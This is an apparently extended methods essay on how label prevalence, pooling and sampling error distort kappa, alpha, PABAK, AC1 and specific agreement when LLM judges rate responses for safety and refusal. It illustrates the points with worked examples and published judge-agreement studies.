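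Prevalence can even reverse the ranking of two pairs of raters. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala plotted kappa against prevalence for several kinds of rater, including some with 95% sensitivity and specificity. By the formula above, a pair of such raters has a kappa of 0.81 at 50% prevalence, compared with 0.63 for the pair with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. At 2% prevalence, the first pair has the lower kappa, 0.25 against 0.35, because its 5% false-alarm rate now matters more than the extra harm it catches. A team that compared two pairs of LLM judges on a balanced test set might therefore get the opposite ranking on ordinary traffic.

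Unsafe labels can be scarce because raters miss unsafe responses, even when those responses aren't rare. In the study by Zec and colleagues, three evaluators classified the designs of 57 clinical trials and put most of them in the category for the most common design. Zec and colleagues think this happened partly because the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise less common designs. Safety raters could have the same weakness. Suppose 20% of responses are unsafe, but each rater catches only a fifth of them and clears 99% of the safe ones. The raters agree on 92% of responses, label fewer than 5% unsafe, and have a kappa of 0.13. Kappa is low here because the raters miss most of the unsafe responses, but it would be easy to blame rare harm instead.

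### When a label almost disappears

In the extreme case, one rater never uses the unsafe label. Suppose rater 1 marks 10 of 1,000 responses unsafe and rater 2 marks none. They agree on 990, so Po is 0.99. Expected agreement (Pe) is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1, which is also 0.99, so Cohen's kappa is 0. It would still be 0 if rater 1 had marked 500 responses unsafe, because a rater who gives every response the same label provides no information about which ones are worse. If neither rater uses the unsafe label, Po and Pe are both 1 and the formula gives 0/0, so kappa is undefined even though the raters agree on every response.

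Krippendorff's alpha behaves similarly. It is undefined if every label is "safe", and exactly 0 if only one label is "unsafe", however large the dataset.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study of LLM judges contains both extremes. It used 300 advice and decision queries and 56 queries about violence and other overt harms, with responses by GPT-4o-Mini, in English and five machine translations. Six judges rated each response's safety and answered yes or no to whether it refused the request. To test each judge's consistency, the researchers compared its answers across the six languages, treating each language as a separate rater. A consistent judge should give the same answer in every language, since translation shouldn't change whether a response is a refusal.

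For the question about refusal, the results were as follows.

| Judge | Advice: agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.37% | 0.16 | 93.70% | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.78% | 0.67 | 99.35% | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.88% | 0.86 | 96.24% | 0.92 |
| Command-A | 99.89% | 0.00 | 95.97% | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.89% | 0.00 | 98.36% | 0.96 |
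| GPT-4o-Mini | 100% | undefined | 96.12% | 0.91 |

Haiku on the advice queries and Llama on the violence queries have almost the same percent agreement, 99.37% and 99.35%, but their alphas are 0.16 and 0.99. The alphas differ because Haiku rarely labeled a response a refusal, while Llama often did. Dividing observed disagreement by 1 − alpha gives the disagreement expected by chance. For Haiku, this is 0.0063 / 0.84 = 0.0075, which implies that only about 0.4% of its labels on the advice queries were refusals, or roughly seven of 1,800. Random labels in that proportion would agree 99.25% of the time, so even perfect agreement would be only 0.75 percentage points above chance, and Haiku's was 0.12 points above. Llama's figures imply that between about a third and two thirds of its labels on the violence queries were refusals. Random labels would then agree only 50–57% of the time, so Llama's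 agreement was far above chance and close to the maximum.

Haiku's results lead to the same conclusion. Its agreement was lower on the violence queries than on the advice queries (93.70% against 99.37%), but its alpha was much higher (0.86 against 0.16).

Rare refusal labels don't fully explain Haiku's low alpha. Gemini's alpha on the advice queries was 0.86, although the same calculation suggests that it used the refusal label about as rarely as Haiku did. Gemini's figures are close to what would result if it had called one response a refusal in all six languages and given one stray refusal label elsewhere. Haiku must have scattered its seven or so refusals over several responses. Because refusal labels were rare, alpha depended on a handful of judgments, and Haiku's alpha was low because those judgments were inconsistent.

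Command-A and Gemma each have 99.89% agreement and an alpha of 0.00, which is what a single refusal label among about 1,800 would produce. GPT-4o-Mini gave no refusal labels, so its alpha is undefined. One label is enough to change alpha from undefined to 0.00, the value for chance-level agreement, so the zeros are not evidence that Command-A and Gemma are worse than GPT-4o-Mini at judging refusal. The advice responses contained too few refusals to test any of the three.

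A second experiment supports this reading. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o-Mini rewrite each advice response in ten ways, for example more formally or with the verdict first, and checked whether the judges' answers stayed the same. The labels were more balanced than in the translation test, and alpha for refusal was 0.66 for Command-A, 0.82 for Gemma and 0.64 for Haiku, even though percent agreement was lower for all three.

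Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that when agreement is high but alpha is low, the agreement reflects the dominance of one label rather than real reliability. This is a good reason not to cite 99% agreement as evidence that a judge can detect refusals. But they acknowledge that a dominant label can also deflate alpha or make it unstable, so a low alpha doesn't show that the judge can't detect refusals. They recommend reporting both agreement and alpha.

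### How the mix of items can raise kappa

The choice of items can also raise kappa. Suppose a test set is half cooking questions and half requests for help with crimes. Two raters look only at the topic. Each independently marks a random 5% of the responses to cooking questions unsafe, and a random 95% of the responses to criminal requests. Within either half, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of responses, which is exactly the level expected by chance, so kappa is 0.

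When the researchers pool the subsets, percent agreement stays at 90.5%. But each rater now labels half of the responses unsafe, so expected agreement drops to 50%.

kappa = (0.905 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.81

This kappa is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale, even though the raters cannot tell one response from another within either subset. The effect is related to Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in pooled data differs from the one within each group.

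Whether 0.81 is misleading depends on what the subsets contain. If every response to a cooking question is safe and every response to a criminal request is unsafe, each rater is right 95% of the time, and the earlier formula gives 0.81 for such raters. Kappa is 0 within each subset only because all its responses have the same correct label. But the model may have refused half of the criminal requests, and those refusals are safe. The raters would then have failed to distinguish refusals from unsafe responses, which is the distinction that matters most, and the pooled kappa would still be 0.81. Researchers can detect this failure by calculating agreement within each subset, provided each contains both safe and unsafe responses.

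Enriched test sets, to which researchers add unsafe items, have a similar effect. For the raters who catch 80% of unsafe responses and clear 98% of safe ones, raising prevalence from 2% to 50% raises kappa from 0.35 to 0.63, even though the raters are no better. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a university teaching page, advises people who plan reliability studies to aim for a balance of positive and negative cases. This is good advice for testing whether raters can recognise unsafe responses, because the sample must contain some. But the resulting kappa applies to the enriched sample and will usually be too high for ordinary traffic.

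If researchers know how they built the sample, they can correct for this by weighting each subset by its share of real traffic. Suppose that requests for help with crimes make up 2% of traffic instead of half. The two raters from the pooled example still agree on 90.5% of responses, but each now labels only 6.8% unsafe. Expected agreement is therefore 87.3%, so kappa is 0.25. Reporting only the test set's kappa of 0.81 would give a very different impression of the same labels.

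Differences in prevalence also make studies hard to compare. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, notes that several authors want researchers to assess prevalence before comparing results from different reliability studies. Equally good raters could produce a kappa of 0.6 on a balanced test set and 0.4 on unselected conversations.

*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) gives an unusually detailed example of pooling. Young and Moody collected 6,675 malicious prompts from eight published sets and had five LLM judges label each one as CODE (a request for working software) or KNOWLEDGE (a request for information). The table below covers the prompts on which all five judges gave a valid label. JailbreakBench had only nine such prompts, so they are included in the pooled row but have no row of their own. The percentages in the second column are shares of all the prompts in each set.

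| Prompt set | Majority label is CODE | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 100% | 98.9% | −0.006 |
| RMCBench | 100% | 97.5% | −0.012 |
| ASTRA | 99.9% | 92.5% | −0.020 |
| RedCode | 100% | 85.0% | −0.081 |
| Scam2Prompt | 71% | 90.1% | 0.768 |
| CySecBench | 39% | 83.9% | 0.664 |
| harmful_behaviors | 24% | 96.3% | 0.910 |
| All eight sets | 71% | 90.4% | 0.767 |

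The judges agreed slightly more on RedCode than on CySecBench, but kappa was below zero on RedCode and 0.664 on CySecBench. All five judges chose CODE on 100 of RedCode's 160 prompts, and exactly one judge chose KNOWLEDGE on each of the other 60. So 60 of their 800 labels, or 7.5%, were KNOWLEDGE.

Po = (100 × 1 + 60 × 0.6) / 160 = 0.850

Pe = 0.925² + 0.075² = 0.861

Fleiss' kappa = (0.850 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861) = −0.08

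If the judges had assigned their 60 KNOWLEDGE labels at random, about eight prompts would have received two or more. None did, which is why kappa is negative. Young and Moody say that the negative values come from the statistic and don't signal disagreement in the usual sense. They call percent agreement the appropriate summary for the four lopsided sets and note that it exceeds 0.80 on all of them.

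This defence is only partly convincing. The familiar cutoff of 0.80 comes from work on alpha, which already corrects for chance. On RedCode, judges who picked CODE at random 92.5% of the time would agree 86.1% of the time, more often than the real judges did. The majority labels may well be correct, because the prompts in these sets are mostly requests for code. But neither 85% agreement nor a negative kappa shows that the judges could identify a KNOWLEDGE request if RedCode contained one.

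The pooled kappa of 0.767 depends partly on differences between the sets. Four sets contain almost only CODE prompts and two others contain mostly KNOWLEDGE prompts, so judges can raise the pooled kappa by telling the sets apart. One can remove this effect by calculating expected disagreement within each set and averaging the results, weighted by the number of prompts. The published figures then give a kappa of about 0.65. The higher value is reasonable for someone who will use the whole collection, but it poorly predicts agreement on a new set of prompts that are all of one type.

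Young and Moody also compare their pooled kappa with the 0.876 from an earlier version of the collection, which had four sets and five different judges. They attribute the drop to the harder mix of prompts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the new judges also agreed less with each other on the same prompts. Both versions include CySecBench, where kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.664, and harmful_behaviors, where it fell from 0.942 to 0.910.

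One proposal is to call a set "prevalence-skewed" when more than 95% or fewer than 5% of its majority labels fall in one category, and to report percent agreement alongside or instead of kappa on such sets. Reporting both is sensible, because without kappa readers would lose the warning that the set can show little about the rare label.

### Sampling error when one label is rare

A dataset may have enough unsafe labels to calculate kappa but too few to estimate it precisely. Suppose two raters label 1,000 responses. Both mark the same 10 unsafe, each marks another 15 unsafe that the other marks safe, and both mark the remaining 960 safe. Po is 0.97. Each rater marks 2.5% of the responses unsafe, so Pe is 0.95125 and kappa is 0.385.

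If the raters had agreed on six of the 30 disputed responses, three as unsafe and three as safe, each would still have 25 unsafe labels. Percent agreement would rise from 97.0% to 97.6%, but kappa would rise from 0.385 to 0.508. If they had instead disagreed on 36 responses, still with 25 unsafe labels each, kappa would fall to 0.262. A difference of 12 responses out of 1,000 is therefore enough to move kappa from the lower end of "fair" to "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. Each response that moves from disagreement to agreement adds 0.02 to kappa here, compared with only 0.002 if the labels were evenly split between safe and unsafe.

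The effective sample is therefore closer to the 40 responses that received at least one unsafe label than to the full 1,000. The standard large-sample formula for Cohen's kappa gives a standard error of 0.089 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.21 to 0.56. If 1,000 responses had produced the same kappa with an even split of labels, the interval would run from about 0.33 to 0.44. The researchers would need about 4,000 responses with the original mix of labels to halve the width of the interval.

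Published results can be even more fragile. Khandelwal describes 45 test prompts, but the percentages and kappas match the judges' reported votes only if there were 30. Assuming 30 prompts, the three judges cast seven pass votes in total, each on a different response. If Qwen3 32B had given one of its three passes to a response that GPT-OSS 120B also passed, kappa for those two judges would have been 0.26 instead of −0.11.

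Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the six judges with each other on refusal. Agreement on the advice responses was 99.77% in both English and Arabic, but alpha was 0.40 in English and 0.60 in Arabic. These figures suggest that the difference in alpha comes from one or two labels out of some 1,800, so it is weak evidence that the judges are more consistent in Arabic.

The same instability affects ordered scales when almost all the scores are the same. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting reasoning from legal texts, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 on a scale for the form of a summary, although the raters gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart. The paper warns that in such cases small fluctuations can move kappa over a wide range, including below zero.

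Zec and colleagues' study has an extreme example. Three evaluators recorded whether each of 57 trials had assigned individuals or whole communities to its treatments, and all three agreed on 84% of the trials. (The paper calls this figure observed agreement, but its label counts are possible only if it means unanimous agreement.) One evaluator never used "community", and the other two used it four and six times. Kappa was 0.042, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 1, which covers every possible value.

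One way to estimate such uncertainty is to bootstrap over items. For the 1,000 responses above, the procedure is:

1. Draw 1,000 responses at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep both raters' labels attached to each response and recalculate kappa.
3. Repeat this many times, sort the resulting kappas, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

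The original sample contains 10 responses that both raters called unsafe. Most resamples would contain between 4 and 16, and kappa would vary with that number. The two raters' labels for a response have to stay together, because shuffling them separately would destroy the agreement being measured. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) offers variance formulas for several raters as an alternative to resampling.

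Resampling single items is wrong if some are near-copies of each other. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' 300 advice queries consist of 50 originals and five variations on each, with different names, places and currencies. A judge that misjudges one version may misjudge the others too. An interval for these data should come from resampling the 50 families of queries, not the 300 individual queries, and would probably be wider.

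The bootstrap also cannot add kinds of cases that the sample lacks. Young and Moody used 10,000 resamples and obtained an interval from −0.099 to −0.064 for RedCode. The interval is narrow, but every resample contains only prompts with at most one dissenting judge, and Fleiss' kappa can't rise above zero on such prompts. A few prompts on which several judges chose KNOWLEDGE could have produced a positive value. The problem would be worse for Command-A's refusal labels. If one response out of 300 carries the only refusal label, about 37% of resamples will omit it and leave alpha undefined. Nearly all the rest will give an alpha of almost exactly zero, so the interval will be very narrow even though the sample contains almost no information about refusals.

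Resampling items also doesn't show what would happen with different raters. For the pooled collection, Young and Moody's interval for kappa runs from 0.755 to 0.777. Kappa rose to 0.832 when they left out one judge, Nemotron-3-Super, and fell to 0.739 when they left out GLM-5.1 instead. Both values lie outside the interval, so the choice of judges mattered more here than the sampling of prompts.

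## Is that low kappa a fault in the statistic, and what could replace it?

The two raters in the previous section each catch 80% of unsafe responses and clear 98% of safe ones, and their kappa falls from 0.63 to 0.35 as prevalence falls from 50% to 2%. Critics of kappa consider this a fault, because the raters are no worse than before. Defenders reply that a sample with few unsafe responses gives little evidence that anyone can recognise one, so kappa should be low. Among the proposed replacements, PABAK and AC1 rise for these raters as unsafe responses become rarer, while specific agreement on the unsafe label falls.

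### What the two sides disagree about

In an example from Gwet, two raters decide whether each of 125 people has a trait. Both say yes for 118 people, and they disagree about the other seven. They agree 94.4% of the time, but Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet expects such raters to be highly reliable and calls the result the opposite of what intuition suggests.

Gwet's general argument starts with raters who are equally accurate on both labels. Their percent agreement doesn't depend on prevalence. For example, the raters with 95% sensitivity and specificity from the previous section agree on 90.5% of responses however rare one label is. The whole drop in their kappa at low prevalence comes from the expected agreement, which Gwet thinks kappa and pi estimate badly when one label is rare. He accepts that some dependence on prevalence is inevitable when raters are more accurate on one label than on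 the other.

*Agree or Disagree?*, Xie's paper in favour of AC1, summarises several defences of kappa. Kraemer, Periyakoil and Noda argued in 2004 that a kappa of zero means either that the raters failed to detect differences between patients or that the patients hardly differed, and that neither is a flaw in the statistic. Vach argued in 2005 that kappa should account for the observed split of labels, and that the effect of the true prevalence is negligible. His first point is sound, but the second holds only over a limited range. For the raters with 80% sensitivity, kappa barely changes between 50% and 10% prevalence but is much lower at 2% prevalence.

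Vach and Gerke (2023) give another argument for correcting raw agreement in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*. If two raters each mark 10% of responses unsafe, they can disagree on at most 20%, even if they never mark the same response unsafe. Agreement of 80% is therefore the lowest possible for this pair, though it would be respectable for a pair who each mark half of responses unsafe.

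Xie is not convinced by Kraemer and colleagues' defence, arguing that two professionally qualified raters who agree on 70, 80 or 90% of cases should get some credit for reliability. But researchers often run an agreement study to find out whether the raters are qualified. In Gwet's example, the raters gave seven "no" labels in total and never both labelled the same person "no". Although their labels are good evidence that nearly everyone has the trait, they give no reason to think either rater can identify the people who don't.

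Much of the dispute is about whether a coefficient should measure the raters' skill or the trustworthiness of their labels. The critics are right that raters can be equally skilled on a balanced sample and on one with little harm, but the defenders are also right that the same raters' "unsafe" labels are less trustworthy on the second sample, because a larger share of them are false alarms. Skill matters most to a team choosing between two groups of annotators, while a team about to train a filter on the labels needs to know how far to trust them.

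According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), Krippendorff drew a related distinction between reliability and agreement in a 2013 exchange with his critics, and acknowledged that alpha doesn't measure agreement. The critics conclude that alpha is not an index of reliability as most researchers understand the word. That is a fair complaint about terminology, since many papers present alpha as a measure of how far raters agreed. But it is a weak objection to using alpha, because percent agreement already shows how often the raters matched, and alpha is useful only if it adds something else.

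### PABAK

PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, dates from a 1993 paper by Byrt, Bishop and Carlin. For two labels it is simply

PABAK = 2Po − 1

so 90% agreement always gives 0.80. Its chance model is that uninformed raters would use both labels equally often, which makes it identical to the S coefficient of 1954.

The name comes from a formula that links it to kappa. Let PI, the prevalence index, be the number of responses that both raters call unsafe minus the number that both call safe, divided by the total. Let BI be the bias index from the earlier discussion of strictness. Xie gives the relationship as

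Cohen's kappa = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

In the earlier table of 200 responses, both raters labeled 40 unsafe and 100 safe, and their disagreements split 50 to 10. PI is −0.30, BI is 0.20 and PABAK is 0.40, so kappa is (0.40 − 0.09 + 0.04) / (1 − 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.368, as before. If PI and BI were both zero, kappa would equal PABAK. PABAK is therefore the kappa of an imaginary table with the same percent agreement, in which the agreements divide evenly between the two labels and each rater chooses "unsafe" in half of the disagreements. The agreements in the previous section's ophthalmology example were rearranged in almost exactly this way.

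The adjustment therefore removes the information that would show whether the raters ever agreed on the rare label. PABAK is the same for two raters who agree on 50 unsafe and 45 safe responses out of 100 as for two who agree on 95 safe responses and no unsafe ones. It is percent agreement on a different scale, so reporting both gives the same result twice. Shankar and Bangdiwala write in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* that Byrt and his colleagues recommended giving the two indices alongside kappa. With the indices, a reader can calculate kappa from PABAK.

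### AC1 and what unsure raters do

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but defines expected agreement differently. Gwet assumes that agreement can be due to chance only when at least one rater is guessing, and that raters guess on only some items. He derives expected agreement from these assumptions in three steps.

1. A guess is a fair coin flip between the two labels, so when at least one rater guesses, they agree half of the time.
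2. The probability that at least one rater guesses is unknown. Gwet approximates it by 4q(1 − q), where q is the pooled share of unsafe labels. This is 1 when the labels are evenly split and approaches 0 as one label takes over.
3. Multiplying the two gives Pe = 2q(1 − q).

At 2% prevalence, the raters with 80% sensitivity label 3.56% of responses unsafe. The second step gives a guessing probability of about 14%, so expected agreement is 6.9%. Under Cohen's kappa, expected agreement for the same labels is 93.1%. With observed agreement of 95.5%, AC1 is (0.955 − 0.069) / (1 − 0.069) = 0.95.

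The second step assumes that raters guess by flipping a coin, which would produce many unsafe labels. If the sample contains hardly any, the raters can't have guessed often. This works when the trait is rare and the guesses are in fact coin flips. It works less well on a balanced sample, where two perfectly accurate raters would split their labels evenly, just as coin flips would, and the approximation would treat them as if somebody had guessed on every response.

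With two labels, writing the coefficients in terms of the prevalence index shows how they differ:

- Scott's pi = (2Po − 1 − PI²) / (1 − PI²)
- PABAK = 2Po − 1
- AC1 = (2Po − 1 + PI²) / (1 + PI²)

An uneven split of labels lowers pi, does not change PABAK, and raises AC1. For the 200 responses, pi is 0.341, PABAK is 0.400 and AC1 is 0.450. Neither pi nor AC1 reflects differences in strictness between raters, because both use pooled label shares.

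Whether AC1's chance term is reasonable depends on the assumption that raters guess by flipping a coin. *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen’s Kappa* (Hertzberg, Xu and Haber, 2006) starts from a similar idea: raters agree systematically on some items, and at least one of them guesses on the rest. In its model, however, each rater has their own guessing rate, and could guess "unsafe" 3% of the time instead of 50%. If the raters are equally strict, the share of items on which they agree systematically equals Scott's pi. So the claim that raters guess on only some items does not by itself favour AC1 over the older coefficients.

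Both models can fit the same labels perfectly. At 2% prevalence, the labels from the raters with 80% sensitivity have the same pattern as labels from either of these imaginary pairs:

- The first pair knows the answer for 35% of responses and guesses on the other 65%, marking 3.56% of the guesses unsafe. Scott's pi is 0.35.
- In the second pair, each rater independently knows the answer for 95.4% of responses and flips a coin on the rest, and 1.3% of the responses are truly unsafe. Gwet's "true" reliability is 0.95.

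The label counts cannot show which description is closer to the truth. Raters seem unlikely to flip a coin when they are unsure of a safety label. A rater who has just marked 50 responses safe will probably mark a doubtful one safe too, while guidelines that require caution would lead raters to mark every doubtful response unsafe. Either way, unsure raters agree far more than half of the time, and AC1 underestimates how much of their agreement is due to chance.

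With more than two labels, AC1 divides by the number of labels minus one:

Pe = [sum of p(1 − p) over all labels] / (K − 1)

where p is the pooled share of each label and K the number of labels on offer. This exposes AC1 to the objection that Scott made to S in 1955. If the raters of the 200 responses had been able to answer "unclear" and neither had done so, Pe would fall from 0.455 to 0.228, and AC1 would rise from 0.45 to 0.61 without a single label changing.

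### Specific agreement

Cicchetti and Feinstein, who described the paradoxes in 1990, preferred to give up the single number. According to *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, they proposed one index for positive decisions and another for negative ones. Let a be the number of responses that both raters call unsafe, d the number that both call safe, and b and c the two kinds of disagreement. Then

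agreement on the unsafe label = 2a / (2a + b + c)

agreement on the safe label = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Specific agreement on the unsafe label is the probability that, for an unsafe label picked at random from both raters' labels, the other rater also labeled that response unsafe. For the 200 responses, it is 80/140 = 0.57, and specific agreement on the safe label is 200/260 = 0.77. Specific agreement does not correct for chance agreement.

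Machine-learning researchers call the first formula the F1 score. If we treat rater 1's labels as the correct answers and rater 2 as a classifier, rater 2's precision is the share of rater 2's unsafe labels that rater 1 also gives, or 40/50 = 0.80. Rater 2's recall is the share of rater 1's unsafe labels that rater 2 also gives, or 40/90 = 0.44. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is again 0.57. Swapping the raters swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so it doesn't matter whose labels we treat as correct.

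This identity is useful when nobody can count the safe items. Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, discuss studies in which experts search the internet or mark phrases in a text. The number of phrases an expert left unmarked isn't well defined, so d is unknown and kappa can't be calculated, but F1 needs only a, b and c. The same problem would arise if raters highlighted the harmful passages in a red-team transcript.

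Kappa also approaches F1 as d grows. In terms of the four counts, Cohen's kappa is

2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

As d grows, the terms without d become negligible and the expression approaches 2a / (2a + b + c). In the next table, the 40 responses that both raters call unsafe and the 60 disagreements stay fixed, while the number of responses that both call safe increases.

| Both say safe | Percent agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Agreement on unsafe |
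|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.0% | 0.368 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.571 |
| 1,000 | 94.5% | 0.545 | 0.891 | 0.938 | 0.571 |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 0.569 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.571 |

A researcher could produce the bottom row by adding thousands of recipes and weather forecasts that nobody would call unsafe. PABAK and AC1 would rise almost to 1, while kappa would rise to no more than 0.571. Kappa would rise even though unsafe responses become rarer, because the added responses cause no false alarms.

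Specific agreement, unlike kappa, includes agreement by chance. Two raters who each mark 41% of responses unsafe at random reach 0.41 on the unsafe label, and two who mark 3.56% reach only 0.04. Using specific agreement as Po and its value under random labelling as Pe corrects for this. For the fixed raters, the result is (0.371 − 0.036) / (1 − 0.036) = 0.35 at 2% prevalence and (0.781 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) = 0.63 at 50%, and both values equal their kappa. The same holds for any two raters and for either label. Cohen's kappa is therefore specific agreement corrected for chance, which is a strong point in its favour. It is low at 2% prevalence because the raters agree poorly on the unsafe label, which is hard to see from their 96% overall agreement.

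### The same raters on every scale

The last column of the next table is for an added pair of raters who ignore the text and mark a random 3.56% of responses unsafe. The fixed raters mark the same percentage unsafe when prevalence is 2%.

| | Fixed raters, 50% unsafe | Fixed raters, 10% unsafe | Fixed raters, 2% unsafe | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 82% | 93% | 96% | 93% |
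| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| PABAK | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| AC1 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Agreement on unsafe | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Agreement on safe | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

On the balanced sample, kappa, PABAK and AC1 are almost the same, so the dispute has little practical effect there. At 2% prevalence, AC1 is 0.95 for raters who find four fifths of the harm and 0.93 for raters who don't read the responses. PABAK differs by only 0.05 between the two groups, while kappa and agreement on the unsafe label each differ by about a third of the scale.

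Two raters who call everything safe would score even higher, with a PABAK and AC1 of 1, while their kappa and their agreement on the unsafe label would be undefined. An undefined value is inconvenient in a results table, but readers can see from it that the sample couldn't show whether the raters agree on what is unsafe.

Bangdiwala's B, which Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend over the other coefficients, has the same weakness. It is a² + d² divided by the sum of the products of the raters' totals for each label. For the fixed raters it rises from 0.68 at 50% prevalence to 0.95 at 2%, where the random raters get 0.93. Shankar and Bangdiwala favor it partly because it stays close to percent agreement when most items fall into one of the two agreement cells, but a reader who wants that can use percent agreement itself.

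### Testing the replacements

Gwet tested AC1 in a simulation where 95% of items had the trait and each rater flipped a coin on 5% of items. He defined true reliability as the number of agreements that both raters reached with certainty, divided by the number of items left after removing chance agreements. Over 500 samples at each of four sizes, from 20 to 100 items, AC1 was on average within 1% of this value, while Cohen's kappa was 32–39% too low. When one rater guessed on 20% of items instead, AC1 was about 1–2% too low and kappa was 56–60% too low.

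Vach and Gerke object that measuring bias in the usual statistical sense means comparing each coefficient with the population value it estimates, whereas Gwet compared them all with a true value taken from the model behind AC1. AC1 was therefore bound to come closest. Their objection is convincing. The simulation shows that AC1 works well if raters guess by flipping coins, but it doesn't show that raters guess this way.

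Vach and Gerke object mainly to AC1's formula, which uses 2q(1 − q) as the agreement expected by chance. That is the probability that two independent raters disagree when each marks a share q of responses unsafe. They find it counterintuitive to compare observed agreement with expected disagreement. This is also why AC1 rises as the labels become more lopsided, even though agreement by luck becomes more likely.

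Their clearest example is the worst case described earlier. In terms of safety labels, two raters each mark 10 of 100 responses unsafe but choose entirely different ones. They agree on 80 responses, the lowest number possible given those counts. Kappa is −0.11 and agreement on the unsafe label is 0, but AC1 is 0.76.

On Landis and Koch's scale, 0.76 would count as "substantial" agreement. Vach and Gerke say nobody should apply those words to AC1, because the scale was meant for kappa and AC1 is usually higher. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning and adds that AC1 and kappa values can't be compared. Vach and Gerke nevertheless found a meta-analysis that combined the two, and a journal letter that criticised researchers for using kappa instead of AC1. They leave open whether AC1 might have a role of its own, with its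 own verbal scale.

A controlled experiment from 2022, which *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* cites in support of the critics, used real raters instead of simulated ones. More than 300 people judged online which bar in a set was longest. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew the right answers. From 9,950 pairs of judgments they assembled 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each, varying the number of categories (two to eight), the difficulty, and the split of correct answers (50–50, 75–25 or 99–1).

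They also estimated how often people agreed by chance. With these bars, people would guess only between the longest and the second longest, so two guessers should agree on the wrong bar about as often as on the right one. The researchers therefore doubled the number of wrong agreements to get chance agreement, and subtracted that from percent agreement to get true reliability. On average, percent agreement was 68.5%, chance agreement 13% and true reliability 55.5%.

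| Coefficient | Variance in true reliability explained |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 84% |
| AC1 | 72% |
| S (PABAK for two labels) | 69% |
| Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha | 31% each |

Kappa, pi and alpha were also more than 31 percentage points too low on average, while the average errors of AC1 and S were close to zero. As the split of correct answers went from even to 99–1, kappa, pi and alpha fell from about 0.37 to about 0.04, although true reliability hardly changed. AC1 and S, however, depended on the number of categories. S rose from 0.40 with two categories to 0.64 with eight, again with almost no change in true reliability.

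This is good evidence that kappa and alpha overestimate how often people agree by chance on an easy perceptual task. It is weaker evidence about safety labels, for three reasons. First, the measure of true reliability is percent agreement minus a correction that averaged 13 points, which favored percent agreement in the comparison. Second, that measure gives the rare answer no special weight. In a session of 100 items with a 99–1 split, about one item has the rare answer, so raters could miss it every time and still score close to the maximum. Third, people who hesitate between two bars of similar length probably do choose almost at random, as AC1 assumes, but people who disagree about whether a joke is harmful may each be quite certain.

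The 384 sessions also overlap, because their 38,400 pairs were drawn from fewer than 10,000. The researchers asked for replications. Simulations with other definitions of the truth have favoured other coefficients, including Cohen's kappa. The experiment supports the critics if the aim is to estimate how often raters agree for good reasons across all items. It did not test whether a high AC1 means that raters can find rare harm.

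### What readers can learn from two recent papers

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) study whether LLM judges favour answers that look well cited. Two annotators checked the test pairs, and the paper reports percent agreement, PABAK and AC1. It omits Cohen's kappa on the grounds that kappa collapses when one label dominates.

This decision makes no difference for the set that matters most to the paper's argument. Both annotators chose the better answer in each of 100 pairs with a moderate gap in quality. They agreed on all 100, choosing the plainer answer in 91 and the other answer in nine, so kappa would have been 1.

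The decision does matter for a second set of 200 naturally occurring pairs that were supposed to be equivalent. Agreement was 92.0%, PABAK 0.840 and AC1 0.918. Both annotators answered "equivalent" for 183 pairs, agreed on a different answer for one, and disagreed on 16. Specific agreement on the other answers is therefore at most 0.11. If every disagreement was between "equivalent" and something else, Cohen's kappa for "equivalent" against the rest would be between 0.07 and 0.10.

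A reader can safely conclude that most of these pairs are equivalent, which is what Zhao and colleagues needed to establish. But the labels don't reliably identify the exceptions. A reader couldn't tell that from 0.840 or 0.918, but a kappa of 0.07 would have led them to look for the reason it was so low.

The published AC1 also depends on how many answers the annotators could choose from. For these counts, it is 0.912 with two possible answers and 0.918 with four. If there were four, the S coefficient would be 0.89 and would no longer equal 2Po − 1.

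In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find and summarise Reddit posts about harm from AI. Two researchers checked samples of its output at each stage, marked each item as acceptable or not, and then settled their differences. They accepted 96% of the summaries as complete. Two people who each accepted a random 96% of summaries would agree on 92% of them, with an AC1 of 0.92 and a kappa of 0. A high AC1 alone would therefore not show that the checkers had read the summaries. If they had, 96% could still be a fair estimate of the share that were complete.

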